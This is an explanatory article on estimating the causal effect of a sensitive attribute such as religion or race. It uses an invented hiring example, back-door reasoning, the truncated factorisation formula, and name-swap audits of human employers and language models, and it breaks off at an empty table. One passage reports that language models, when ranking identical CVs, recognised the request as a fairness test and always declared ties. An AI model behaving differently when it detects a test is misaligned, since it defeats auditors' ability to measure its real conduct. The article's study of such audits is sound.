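# Computing the causal effect of a sensitive attribute from observational data: back-door adjustment and the truncated factorisation formula

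## The question: how much of a gap between groups does the attribute cause?

A sensitive attribute, also called a protected attribute, is a trait such as sex, race, religion, age or disability that should not bring anyone worse treatment. Records of hiring, lending and pay often show a gap between groups that differ in such a trait. We can't tell from the size of the gap how much of it the trait causes, because the groups usually differ in other ways too, such as where people grew up. Causal inference, a branch of statistics, offers methods for separating the trait's effect from the effects of these other differences. Under certain assumptions, these methods work without an experiment, using only recorded data.

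### A thousand job applicants

Consider an invented employer with 1,000 applicants. Its files hold four facts about each of them, coded 0 or 1. C=1 means birth in a poorer region, A=1 membership of a minority religion, M=1 a university degree and Y=1 a job offer. Here A is the sensitive attribute, and Y is the outcome, the decision that the attribute may affect. The following probabilities describe the applicants (the vertical bar reads "given"):

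P(C=1) = 0.5

P(A=1 | C=1) = 0.8 and P(A=1 | C=0) = 0.2

P(M=1 | A, C) = 0.6 − 0.1A − 0.2C

P(Y=1 | A, M, C) = 0.3 + 0.4M − 0.1A − 0.1C

So the minority makes up 80% of applicants from the poorer region and 20% of those from the richer one. A majority applicant from the richer region has a 60% chance of holding a degree; minority religion lowers that by 10 percentage points and the poorer region by 20. A degree adds 40 points to the chance of an offer, while minority religion and the poorer region each take off 10. For 1,000 people this gives:

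| Region of birth (C) | Religion (A) | Degree (M) | Applicants | Chance of an offer | Offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer (0) | Majority (0) | No (0) | 160 | 30% | 48 |
| Richer (0) | Majority (0) | Yes (1) | 240 | 70% | 168 |
| Richer (0) | Minority (1) | No (0) | 50 | 20% | 10 |
| Richer (0) | Minority (1) | Yes (1) | 50 | 60% | 30 |
| Poorer (1) | Majority (0) | No (0) | 60 | 20% | 12 |
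| Poorer (1) | Majority (0) | Yes (1) | 40 | 60% | 24 |
| Poorer (1) | Minority (1) | No (0) | 280 | 10% | 28 |
| Poorer (1) | Minority (1) | Yes (1) | 120 | 50% | 60 |

The 500 minority applicants receive 128 offers, a rate of 25.6%. The 500 majority applicants receive 252, or 50.4%. The observed gap is the difference between these rates, P(Y=1 | A=1) − P(Y=1 | A=0). Here it is −24.8 points, and the minus sign means that the minority does worse. Some papers call this quantity total variation, including *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026).

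This gap has three sources. Within each region, minority applicants are less likely to hold a degree. The employer also makes fewer offers to them than to majority applicants from the same region with the same schooling. Finally, four in five minority applicants come from the poorer region, whose people fare worse whatever their religion. Only the first two sources are effects of religion. Religion's total effect on offers is −14 points, of which −10 is direct and −4 comes through the degree. The remaining −10.8 points of the gap come from region.

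### Drawing the causes

To decide which differences count as effects of religion, we need to specify what affects what. A causal graph is a diagram that does this with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. No chain of arrows leads back to where it started. The graph for the hiring example has six arrows: C → A, C → M, C → Y, A → M, A → Y and M → Y. The variable at the tail of an arrow is a parent of the variable at its head, which is its child. Traag and Waltman (2022), in *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, also use the usual terms "ancestors" for all variables upstream of a given variable and "descendants" for all those downstream.

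An arrow allows for a direct effect, which may turn out to be zero. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) points out that a missing arrow is the stronger assumption, because it rules a direct effect out. The hiring graph has an arrow between every pair of variables, so it assumes only that the arrows point the right way and that no variable outside the four is a common cause of any two of them.

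Region is a confounder of religion and job offers, meaning a common cause of both. People born in the poorer region are more likely to belong to the minority and, whatever their religion, less likely to get an offer. Religion and offers would therefore be correlated in the records even if no employer, school or university took religion into account.

The degree is a mediator. Religion affects the degree, and the degree affects the offer, along the chain A → M → Y. Any disadvantage the minority faces in getting to university therefore affects the employer's decision through the degree, and it counts as part of the effect of religion even though it arose before anyone applied for the job.

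The same variable can play a different role on another path, where a path is any route along the arrows, with or against their direction. On A → M ← C → Y, two arrows point into the degree, which makes it a collider on that path. A path with a collider carries no association unless the analyst conditions on the collider. Conditioning means looking only at people with one value of a variable or comparing people who share a value. Controlling for the variable in a regression has the same effect, as does using it to decide who stays in the sample. To isolate this effect, suppose there were 250 applicants in each combination of religion and region, so that the two were unrelated. Among the degree holders, 75 of the 200 minority members would come from the poorer region (37.5%), against 100 of the 250 majority members (40%). A minority member with a degree has overcome one obstacle and is a little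 less likely to have faced the other as well. This small difference arises solely from restricting the comparison to graduates.

A graph leaves open how strong an effect is and what form it takes. Structural equations fill this in. Each variable has one equation, which works out its value from the values of its parents and from a disturbance, a term that stands for everything else about the person. For the hiring example they are:

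C = 1 if U_C < 0.5

A = 1 if U_A < 0.2 + 0.6C

M = 1 if U_M < 0.6 − 0.1A − 0.2C

Y = 1 if U_Y < 0.3 + 0.4M − 0.1A − 0.1C

and each variable is 0 otherwise. The four disturbances are random numbers between 0 and 1, independent of one another. One can think of U_Y as the impression that the applicant leaves at the interview, with low numbers for good impressions. A minority applicant from the poorer region without a degree gets an offer only if U_Y falls below 0.1, which is the 10% in the table. Unlike equations in algebra, these run in one direction. A change in religion alters the chance of a degree, but handing someone a degree does not alter their religion.

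### Seeing a religion and setting it

An intervention, written do(A=1), sets A to 1 for everyone and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. In the structural equations, this means replacing only the second line with A = 1. In the graph, it means deleting the arrow from region to religion, because region no longer affects A.

Setting A=1 for everyone differs from selecting the people who already have A=1. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2013) illustrates this with a garden sprinkler. Someone who sees the sprinkler running may infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained, but someone who has just turned it on may not, because their action has no bearing on the weather. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) applies the distinction to people, contrasting the individuals who have a certain value of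 an attribute with the whole population when that value is fixed.

In the hiring example, 80% of the actual minority applicants were born in the poorer region. Under do(A=1) every applicant belongs to the minority, so half come from each region, as in the whole applicant pool. The offer rate is therefore 31%, higher than the 25.6% among actual minority applicants. Under do(A=0) it is 45%, lower than the 50.4% among actual majority applicants, because the actual majority has a larger share of people from the richer region.

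The total effect is the difference between the two interventions, P(Y=1 | do(A=1)) − P(Y=1 | do(A=0)), or 31% − 45% = −14 percentage points. It includes every causal path from religion to the offer. Setting religion does not change region, but it does change the share of applicants with a degree, which would be 50% under do(A=0) and 40% under do(A=1). The total effect should include this change, because having fewer degrees is one of the consequences of belonging to the minority. People dispute whether setting a person's religion is a meaningful idea, but the definition requires only the equations.

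The direct effect is the part of the total effect that does not pass through the listed mediators. To isolate it, we change A from 0 to 1 for everybody but leave each person with the degree, or lack of one, that they would have had under A=0. Offers then fall by 10 points. For the indirect effect, we keep A at 0 in the employer's decision and change only the degrees to what they would have been under A=1, which lowers offers by 4 points. Which effects count as direct depends on the list of mediators. If the files also held interview scores, and interviewers marked the minority down, some of the 10 points would move from the direct effect to an indirect one, even though the hiring was the same.

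The figures −10, −4 and −10.8 add up to the observed gap partly because every probability in the example is a sum of separate contributions. Zhang and Bareinboim (2017), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, prove that the direct, indirect and confounded parts add up to the observed gap in linear models of this kind. If a degree helped majority applicants more than minority ones, the direct and indirect effects would generally not add up to the total effect. The total effect would still equal the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the opposite change, from A=1 to A=0, by a rule that Berarducci and colleagues give.

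### When the records are enough

Anyone with the table can compute the observed gap. The total effect is harder to compute because it compares an all-minority population with an all-majority one, and the employer has records of neither. *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) attributes the difficulty to the effect of an intervention being a property of the causal model that generated the data, which the data's distribution alone does not determine; the causal graph can sometimes supply the missing information. An effect is identified if the observed distribution and the causal graph together determine its value uniquely. Any two models with the same graph and distribution must then have the same effect, and one formula computes it for all such models. If two such models can have different effects, more data of the same kind will not help. In the hiring example, the total effect is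 identified and can be computed with either the truncated factorisation formula or back-door adjustment. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2022), in *Identifiability of Causal-based Fairness Notions*, state the general result that effects of this kind are always identifiable when the unobserved disturbances are independent, but only sometimes when they are not.

The answer depends on the graph as much as on the table. Suppose an analyst reversed the arrow between region and religion, arguing that minority families had to settle in poorer regions because of their faith. Region would then be a mediator, no confounder would remain, and the total effect of religion would be the whole gap of −24.8 points. The 1,000 records fit both graphs equally well, so choosing between them requires knowledge of how people come to have their religion and birthplace.

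### What an auditor does with the two numbers

An auditor of a hiring or lending system normally starts with the observed gap, because computing it requires only each applicant's group and the decision they received. But the gap alone does not establish that group membership caused the decisions, and the law sometimes requires evidence of causation. Makhlouf and colleagues note that in US disparate-treatment cases, where the complaint is that a decision-maker treated someone worse because of a protected trait, the plaintiff must show a causal connection between the trait and the decision.

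The gap between groups can be very large even when the attribute has no effect on the outcome. Zhang and Bareinboim imagine a company that hires all applicants with a high level of education and rejects everyone else. Education makes people less religious in this example, so believers are less educated on average. A rejected applicant sues, and the court finds the largest possible gap in hiring between believers and non-believers, even though the total effect of religion on hiring is zero.

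A sensitive attribute can also have a causal effect when the observed gap is zero. Makhlouf and colleagues give the example of an automated system that decides which teachers to dismiss and is suspected of penalising those who were given weak classes. The level of the class is treated as the sensitive attribute. Teachers with weak and strong classes lose their jobs at the same rate, 5.8%, so an auditor who looked only at the observed gap would pass the system. But the neighbourhood of the school affects both the level of the class and the chance of dismissal. If all teachers had weak classes, 13% would lose their jobs, compared with 4.4% if all had strong ones.

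Knowing the total effect and its parts also helps predict what a remedy will do. If the invented employer stops taking religion into account and changes nothing else, the direct effect of 10 points disappears and the observed gap shrinks from 24.8 points to 14.8. Someone who had attributed the whole gap to the employer's treatment of the minority would expect it to vanish, and might conclude from the remaining 14.8 points that the employer was still discriminating by religion.

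The observed gap is still useful, because the total effect leaves out the 10.8 points that come from region, and an auditor may well care about those. The employer lowers an applicant's chances by 10 points for being born in the poorer region. This penalty is hard to defend as a judgement of ability, and it falls mostly on the minority. Redlining, in which lenders refuse loans to certain districts, creates the same problem. In Zhang and Bareinboim's comparison of measures, the observed gap reflects direct, indirect and confounded disparities without separating them, while the total effect misses the confounded part.

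A total effect also doesn't show how the attribute causes the disadvantage. Plečko and Bareinboim construct two models of university admissions, loosely based on a 1970s dispute at Berkeley, in which men are 14 percentage points more likely than women to get a place. In one model, the university ignores sex, but women apply more often to departments that admit fewer people. In the other, it ignores the department and favours men. Neither model has a confounder, so the total effect equals the 14-point gap in both, and only the direct effect distinguishes them. *PopResume* (2026), which tests AI systems that screen résumés, also splits the total effect of a protected attribute into a direct part and a part that runs through mediators.

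Effects along different routes can also cancel out. In one simulation by Zhang and Bareinboim, a direct effect and an indirect effect of about 80 points each offset each other so closely that the observed gap and the total effect were both below one point. Averages over many jobs can similarly hide gaps in particular jobs. HRD's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* reports on a Stanford study of 4 million applications, which found that a tool can pass an audit of its overall figures and still screen out Black and Asian candidates for particular roles.

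Traag and Waltman insist that data cannot settle the separate question of whether an effect is wrong. Their example is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a US case about a company that required a high-school diploma. Race affected who had a diploma, so the requirement kept out more applicants of some races than of others, although it did not mention race. The court held that the company's business did not justify the requirement. If the job had needed what the diploma certifies, the court might have judged the rule differently, even though the effect of race on hiring would have been just as large.

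## Why the attribute cannot usually be randomised, and what experiments measure instead

### What a randomised trial would deliver

The standard way to measure a treatment's effect in medicine is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who receives the treatment. Suppose a researcher could assign religion by tossing a coin for each of the 1,000 people in the hiring example, early enough in life for religion to affect their schooling. Region would then no longer affect religion, just as under an intervention, and the plain difference between the groups would be the total effect, −14 points.

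Statisticians explain why this works with potential outcomes. Each applicant has two of them: Y_1, the decision they would get as a member of the minority, and Y_0, the decision they would get as a member of the majority. Only one of the two ever happens. Ignorability means that the potential outcomes are independent of the religion that the person actually has. It allows the second step in this line:

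P(Y=1 | A=1) = P(Y_1=1 | A=1) = P(Y_1=1)

The first step holds because the decision a minority applicant receives is their Y_1. The second holds if minority applicants are representative of all applicants with respect to Y_1. The same reasoning applies to A=0, so under ignorability the observed gap equals P(Y_1=1) − P(Y_0=1), the total effect. Assigning A by coin toss ensures ignorability because nothing about a person influences how the coin lands. Makhlouf and colleagues note that a randomised trial therefore removes the need for identification.

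In the employer's files, ignorability fails. If the minority applicants had belonged to the majority all along, 39.6% of them would have received offers, compared with 50.4% of the actual majority applicants. Region accounts for this 10.8-point difference. Randomisation removes it on average, though in a trial with 500 people on each side, chance would still typically shift the measured gap by about 3 points. That error shrinks as the trial grows, but the 10.8-point difference remains however many files the employer collects.

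### Why nobody runs this trial

A randomised trial of sex or race is physically impossible or close to it. Makhlouf and colleagues consider a woman who was rejected for a job. To observe the decision she would have received as a man, someone would have to go back in time and change her sex. Race usually depends on descent, and researchers can't change a person's ancestors. They can't randomly assign religious belief either, although people do convert. At most, they could ask people to join or leave a congregation, and many would refuse.

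The trial would also be unethical. Assigning a religion violates freedom of conscience, and newborns can't consent. If the researchers are right to suspect discrimination, they would be exposing half of the participants to it for life.

Even without these objections, a trial of the total effect on job offers at the age of 30 would have to start at the beginning of life and run for 30 years, because parents and teachers respond to a child's sex, race or religion long before any employer does. Its result would describe how a past generation grew up. Assigning the attribute later would measure a smaller effect. If a coin toss assigned people's religion only on the day they applied for the job, the assigned religion could not affect whether they had a degree, and the trial would show an effect of −10 points instead of −14.

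### Randomising the name on a CV

Experimenters avoid these obstacles by changing the application that an employer reads rather than the applicant. *Which Effect of Race?* (Leavitt, 2026) explains that the effect is the difference between how a decision-maker would respond to a Black person and how the same decision-maker would respond if they encountered a different, White person instead, so nobody's race has to change.

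In a correspondence study, researchers send employers fictitious applications that differ in a signal of race, sex or religion. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent 4,870 fictitious CVs in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They chose first names that Massachusetts birth records showed to be distinctively Black or White, and dropped those that people in Chicago did not readily link to the expected race. For most advertisements, they sent two stronger and two weaker CVs. Within each pair, they randomly assigned a Black-sounding name, such as Lakisha Washington, to one CV and a White-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh, to the other.

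Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. This difference of 3.2 percentage points was about as large as the benefit of eight more years of work experience. A stronger CV raised the callback rate by 2.3 points for applicants with White-sounding names but by 0.5 points for those with Black-sounding names, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

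The random assignment gave both groups equally good CVs, with 72% in each group listing a college degree. Differences in education therefore can't explain the callback gap. For the same reason, the experiment could not detect any disadvantage that Black Americans face in getting a degree. It measured the effect of the name on the employer's response, with the rest of the CV held fixed.

Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment measured only callbacks, so it provides no direct evidence about job offers or wages. They acknowledge that "we are not assigning race but only race-specific names". Some employers may have overlooked the names, and many Black applicants have names that do not signal their race. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* that changing a name can count as changing a race, but this is disputed.

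Kline, Rose and Walters (2021), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, ran a much larger correspondence study, sending more than 83,000 applications to 108 large employers. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a response by 2.1 percentage points. The fifth of companies with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies that discriminated against Black applicants. Male and female names did about equally well on average, but the gender gap varied between companies with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points, so some employers probably favoured men and others women.

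Religion is harder to signal on its own, because in France a Muslim name usually suggests a foreign origin as well. In *Anti-Muslim discrimination in France*, Valfort (2020) therefore made all her fictitious applicants come from Lebanon, some of them Muslim and some Christian. She also varied how religious they appeared to be. In responses to over 6,200 job advertisements, she found no significant disadvantage for Muslims who were not religious, but religious Muslims had to send twice as many applications as religious Christians to get a callback. The result of such an experiment thus depends on how religious the applicant appears, as well as on which religion the CV signals.

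### A perfect swap in the hiring example

Suppose an auditor sends the invented employer each of its 1,000 applications twice, once with each religion, and the employer reads the religion correctly every time. The employer makes offers to 43% of the majority versions and 33% of the minority versions. The difference of −10 points is the direct effect. The swap does not measure the 4 points that come through the degree, because region and degree stay fixed, so both sets of applications contain the same 450 graduates.

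An auditor does not have to keep the rest of the CV the same. Leavitt shows that one randomised experiment can yield a whole family of effects, depending on which traits the researcher allows to vary along with race or religion. He objects that strict matching can produce comparisons that few people had in mind. An earlier French study compared a Senegalese Muslim with a Senegalese Christian, while the public debate was about Muslims of North African origin and Christians of European origin. In the hiring example, three ways of composing the CVs give three different answers:

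| Region and degree on the CVs | Offers, minority versions | Offers, majority versions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical in both versions | 33% | 43% | −10 points |
| As common as in each actual religious group | 25.6% | 50.4% | −24.8 points |
| Region identical; degrees as common as among that region's members of each religion | 31% | 45% | −14 points |

Each row describes a real effect on the employer, who would respond differently to the two sets of CVs. The choice between them can determine whether a study finds an effect. When Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on Hispanic voters, he found no preference for Hispanic candidates when all other traits were held equal, but he found one when those traits varied with ethnicity.

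Only the CVs in the last row give the total effect of religion. To write them, the auditor must already know how religion changes people's chances of a degree in each region. The auditor has to get this information from data on people's lives, because the employer's responses don't contain it.

### Swapping names for a language model

Employers now also use language models to screen applications, and an auditor can control a model's input exactly. The auditor can change the name on a CV, keep every other word and collect the model's output for both versions. The auditor therefore sees both potential outcomes, whereas one always remains unknown for a human applicant.

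Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave fourteen models pairs of applicant profiles that differed only in a Black- or White-sounding name. Each model decided "yes" or "no" on callbacks for 24,024 pairs, based on about 6,000 real job postings. GPT-3.5, from 2023, called back White names more often, by 2.12 percentage points. Of the thirteen later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant difference. Gao and colleagues describe the GPT-3.5 gap as larger than that of human employers, which they put at 1.6 points. However, Kline and colleagues report a gap of 2.1 points for human employers, almost the same as GPT-3.5's.

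The reversal may not persist in newer models. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 hiring, lending and medical triage requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applicants individually, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between ethnic groups showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap was −0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to +0.2. But the study used only twelve basic profiles in each area, and its ranking tests for lending and triage were too imprecise to rule out small effects.

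Other cues can have an effect even when names have none. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made male and female versions of 2,484 CVs and asked five models, mostly older or smaller ones such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, to estimate a salary. All five gave the male versions higher estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82%. But besides the name, title and pronouns, the men's CVs also used words such as "decisive" and the women's used words such as "empathetic".

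Keita and colleagues then separated the two kinds of cue on 300 CVs, using four models and two recruiter roles. Masculine wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, while a man's name, title and pronouns raised it in only four. Where the effect of the name, title and pronouns was detectable, it made up about a third to three fifths of the gap. An auditor who swapped only names would therefore have reported a smaller gap than one who swapped everything, and in some combinations no clear gap.

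A small average effect can also conceal changes for individual applicants. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million CV summaries under names from eight combinations of race and sex. They ran every prompt twice to see how much the text varied when the name stayed the same. The facts in the summaries stayed largely stable. The sentence judging the applicant's fit for the job shifted slightly with the name, and in rare cases by a lot, but no group was consistently worse off. In a simulated hiring process, these differences made decisions less stable, which a test that only compares group averages could miss.

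The format of the test also affects the result. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, models ranked four candidates with identical CVs and different names, and declared a tie every time. They also declared ties when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models afterwards what such requests were for, 89% of the answers described a test of fairness or bias. The figure was 2% when the CVs differed in quality, which disguised the comparison. In the disguised rankings, being listed first helped a candidate by 0.11 positions, at least as much as any ethnic difference the researchers measured.

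Such differences make it hard to call one model fairer than another. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compares ten tests on the same ten models. The tests consistently detected bias, but their rankings of the models were no more consistent than chance. The models tended to favour women when forced to choose, but to reproduce stereotypes that favour men when allowed to write freely.

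Even an exact swap measures only how the model's output changes with that input. It does not change the schooling that led to the CV. If the invented employer made its decisions with a model that treated degrees and regions as before but ignored religion, swapping religion would never change the decision. Religion would still lower people's chances by 4 points, because the minority would still have fewer degrees.

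### CVs that resemble the population

*PopResume* is designed to include the part of the effect that passes through qualifications. Its 60,884 synthetic CVs cover five occupations and are built from US survey records of people's sex, race, age, state and education. It adds work experience estimated from a second survey and names drawn from official statistics. Men and women in the data therefore differ in education and experience roughly as they do among employed Americans aged 18 to 44, whereas swapping only the name on a CV would remove these differences.

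This design does not randomise the attribute. Language models score each CV from 0 to 100, and the researchers use a causal graph and statistical adjustment to calculate the effect of sex or race from the differences between records. The total effect includes the part that runs through education and experience, comparable to the −4 points in the hiring example. It is still an effect on a model's score, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on whether the graph is correct.

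The researchers examined 120 combinations of model, occupation, CV format and attribute. In 53, the attribute affected the score both through qualifications and through the name or address. In six, the effect ran only through qualifications, so swapping names would probably have shown no effect. Adding a profile photo noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons.

*PopResume* also reports a direct effect in 49 of the 80 combinations in which the CV did not state the attribute. This result needs some caution because a model that reads only text can learn an applicant's sex only from that text, chiefly from the first name, which is already listed as a mediator. Before the calculation, *PopResume* merged some variables with many values into broader categories. If it did this with names, whatever a name conveys beyond its category could appear as a direct effect.

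The way the researchers assigned names may also weaken the signal of race. They assumed that first names depend only on sex and age, and surnames only on race. A Black applicant in *PopResume* is therefore no more likely to be called Lakisha than a White applicant of the same sex and age, although Bertrand and Mullainathan relied on racial differences in first names.

### Sex at conception as a natural lottery

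Researchers can't assign sex, but it is determined almost at random. A child's sex normally depends on whether the sperm carries an X or a Y chromosome, and the odds are nearly even in both rich and poor families. Region, parents' income and parents' education therefore have almost no influence on it. If A in the hiring example stood for sex and the other probabilities stayed the same, half of the women and half of the men would come from the poorer region, and the observed gap would be −14 points without any adjustment.

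A researcher with records of everyone conceived in a given year could compare the incomes of women and men at age 30 and treat the difference as the total effect of sex. In practice the records start at birth, which usually matters little, although pregnancy loss may differ slightly by sex, and in some countries parents abort more female than male foetuses. The researcher would also have to account for people who had died, emigrated or never looked for work. An employer's files are a poor substitute, because sex can affect who applies for a job.

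The difference would include everything that follows from a person's sex, such as biology, upbringing, schooling, choice of occupation, parenthood and treatment by employers. The lottery alone could not show how much each contributes, because it assigns sex but not degrees. If the researcher compared only graduates, region could become related to sex again, because the degree is a collider on the path A → M ← C → Y.

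Race and religion are not assigned at random. Children usually get both from their parents, who also pass on a neighbourhood, a social position and sometimes money. Even with the records of a whole birth cohort, a researcher would have to use calculation to separate the effect of a child's race or religion from the effects of the family's circumstances.

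## The truncated factorisation formula and the assumption behind it

The truncated factorisation formula uses probabilities from ordinary records to calculate what would happen under an intervention. It starts from the joint distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of region, religion, degree and offer. It splits this distribution into one factor for each variable and leaves out the factor for the sensitive attribute. The formula relies on a strong assumption about causes missing from the graph.

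### Which causes may be missing

The assumption is that the model is Markovian. *An Introduction to Causal Inference* (Pearl, 2009) uses this term for a model whose graph has no cycles (chains of arrows that lead back to their start) and whose disturbances are jointly independent, meaning that knowing any number of them reveals nothing about the rest. Checking the disturbances in pairs is not enough to establish this. If two people each toss a fair coin and a third notes whether the coins match, any two of the three results are independent, but together they determine the third.

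In a Markovian model, the files can omit a cause that directly affects only one variable in the graph, because it can remain part of that variable's disturbance. For example, a bad night's sleep before the interview lowers an applicant's chance of an offer, and a grandparent's conversion may decide someone's religion, but neither directly affects any other variable in the graph. The files can also omit an interview score that religion affects and that in turn affects the offer, because the arrow from religion to the offer then includes this route.

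The graph must include every common cause of any two of its variables. Suppose it omits parental wealth, and wealthy parents both pay for university and know people at the company. Their children would tend to have a favourable U_M, the disturbance for the degree, and a favourable U_Y, the disturbance for the offer, so the two disturbances would not be independent. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, use the term causal sufficiency for the absence of such omitted common causes.

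Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, requires anyone who suspects a factor of this kind to add it to the graph, even if nobody has measured it. The disturbances of the larger model may then be independent again. But the employer's data has no column for parental wealth, so the analyst cannot fill in every term in the formula. *Verifying formulas for interventional distributions* (2026) makes the same point more generally, stating that the formula applies to the full graph, including its hidden variables, and that the observed data may not determine the result.

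The formula can be used as it stands only if the graph includes every common cause of any two of its variables and the files record every variable in the graph. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) describes the Markovian assumption as a strong constraint in many settings. It is strong for religion or race, because families pass on many other things along with them.

### How the assumption differs from ignorability

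Ignorability concerns the relation between one attribute and one outcome, and assigning the attribute by coin toss would ensure it. The Markovian assumption covers the whole graph and implies a weaker form of ignorability, which holds among people who share the same values of the attribute's parents.

In the hiring example, religion (A) has one parent, region (C). Y_1, the decision an applicant would get if we set A=1 in the structural equations, depends only on C, U_M and U_Y. The applicant's actual religion depends only on C and U_A. Among people from the same region, C is constant, so Y_1 and religion could be related only if U_A were related to U_M or U_Y. The Markovian assumption rules this out, so religion is ignorable within each region.

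Ignorability does not imply that the model is Markovian. Suppose ambitious people are more likely to finish a degree and also do better at interviews, and ambition is independent of religion and region. If the graph omits ambition, the model is not Markovian, because ambition is a common cause of the degree and the offer. Religion is still ignorable within each region, and the formula would still give the correct total effect of religion. But an analyst who used the same formula to predict the offer rate if everyone had a degree would attribute some of the benefits of ambition to the degree.

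Wang and colleagues draw this contrast too. Ignorability, typically assumed for a single effect, identifies only that effect, whereas independent disturbances identify the effects of all interventions in the model. Someone who cares only about religion could therefore assume less. But it is hard to judge whether ignorability holds, because that means judging how people's actual religion relates to decisions they never received. Pearl considers this a formidable mental task and argues that it is easier to judge what causes what. One can then derive ignorability from the graph, as above.

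### One factor for each variable

Any joint distribution can be written as a chain of conditional probabilities. For the four variables in the hiring example:

P(c, a, m, y) = P(c) × P(a | c) × P(m | c, a) × P(y | c, a, m)

Lowercase letters stand for particular values, so P(a | c) is the chance of religion a among people from region c. This equation is a rule of probability, so it holds without causal assumptions and for any ordering of the variables.

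A Markovian model allows us to shorten the factors. Because the graph has no cycles, we can list its variables V_1, ..., V_n so that parents always come before their children. Each variable V_i depends only on its parents and its own disturbance. The variables earlier in the list depend only on their own disturbances, which are independent of the disturbance of V_i. Once we know the parents of V_i, the other earlier variables therefore tell us nothing more about it. Every factor reduces to the probability of a variable given its parents:

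P(v_1, ..., v_n) = product over all i of P(v_i | parents of V_i)

For example, the share of applicants who come from the poorer region, belong to the minority, have a degree and receive an offer is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.06. This matches the 60 such people among the 1,000 applicants.

In the hiring graph, the parents of each variable are all the variables before it, so no term in the factorisation could be shortened. A graph with fewer arrows can be tested against the records. Without the arrow from region to the offer, applicants with the same religion and schooling would have to be equally likely to get an offer in both regions. But 60% of minority graduates from the richer region get an offer, compared with 50% of those from the poorer one, so that graph would be wrong. The graph with all six arrows is compatible with any pattern in the four columns, so the records can't show that it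 is wrong.

Reversing the arrow between region and religion gives a graph that fits the data equally well, because its product, P(a) × P(c | a) × P(m | a, c) × P(y | a, m, c), gives the same joint distribution. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) warns that a factorisation that fits the data may stop holding when someone intervenes on one of the variables. To predict the result of an intervention, we also need causal assumptions.

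### Removing the factor for the attribute

Under do(A=a), the equation for religion becomes A = a, and the equations for region, degree and offer stay as they were. The new model still has no cycles, and its disturbances are still independent. It is therefore Markovian too, and its joint distribution also splits into one factor per variable. Writing P* for probabilities after the intervention:

P*(c, a, m, y) = P*(c) × P*(a) × P*(m | a, c) × P*(y | a, m, c)

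Religion no longer depends on region, so its factor is P*(a) instead of P*(a | c). This factor equals 1 because everyone has religion a, and any combination with the other religion has probability 0.

The remaining factors are the same as before the intervention under two assumptions. The first is modularity, which means that we can set one variable without changing the mechanisms of the others. After the intervention, a person from region c still gets a degree if U_M is below 0.6 − 0.1a − 0.2c. The second is that the disturbances are independent, which ensures that the recorded frequencies reflect this mechanism alone. If U_M had an unusual distribution among members of the minority for some hidden reason, the recorded share of graduates among them would reflect that as well as the effect of their religion. Given both assumptions, P*(m | a, c) equals the recorded P(m | a, c), and the same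 argument applies to the factors for the region and the offer.

This gives the truncated factorisation formula for the hiring example:

P(c, m, y | do(A=a)) = P(c) × P(m | a, c) × P(y | a, m, c)

In general, we multiply the factors of all variables except A and insert the value a wherever A appears as a parent:

P(v | do(A=a)) = product over all V_i other than A of P(v_i | parents of V_i), evaluated at A=a

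To get the chance of an offer alone, we add up the probabilities for every combination of the other variables:

P(y | do(A=a)) = sum over c and m of P(c) × P(m | a, c) × P(y | a, m, c)

*From Dependence to Causation* (2016) lists modularity as a separate condition in its derivation, which helps because modularity can fail even when the graph is otherwise correct. Wang and colleagues mention treatments that change how people report the outcome. Whether modularity makes sense for traits such as race and sex is disputed.

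The structural equations also assume that each applicant's result depends only on that applicant's own characteristics. Statisticians call this the absence of interference, and competition for jobs can violate it. If the invented employer had 380 posts and always filled them from its 1,000 applicants, the offer rate would be 38% whether everyone belonged to the minority or to the majority. The −14 points could then at most describe the average effect of changing one applicant's religion while everyone else's stayed the same.

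### Why every group must occur in the records

The formula uses P(m | a, c) and P(y | a, m, c), which are defined only if the records contain people with religion a from region c. This is the positivity assumption. In the hiring example, it requires both religions to occur in both regions, but not every combination of religion, region and degree. If no minority applicant from the poorer region had a degree, P(M=1 | A=1, C=1) would be zero, so the term for such graduates would drop out of the sum and we would not need to know how employers treat them.

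Suppose, however, that nobody born in the richer region belonged to the minority. The records would still show that 22% of minority applicants from the poorer region get an offer. But half of all applicants come from the richer region, and their offer rate as members of the minority could be anything from 0% to 100%. The rate for all applicants under do(A=1) could then be anywhere from 11% to 61%, and the total effect anywhere from −34 to +16 percentage points.

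### The calculation for the hiring example

With the probabilities that describe the 1,000 applicants, the sum has four terms for each religion:

| Region (C) | Degree (M) | Everyone in the minority, do(A=1) | Everyone in the majority, do(A=0) |
|---|---|---|---|
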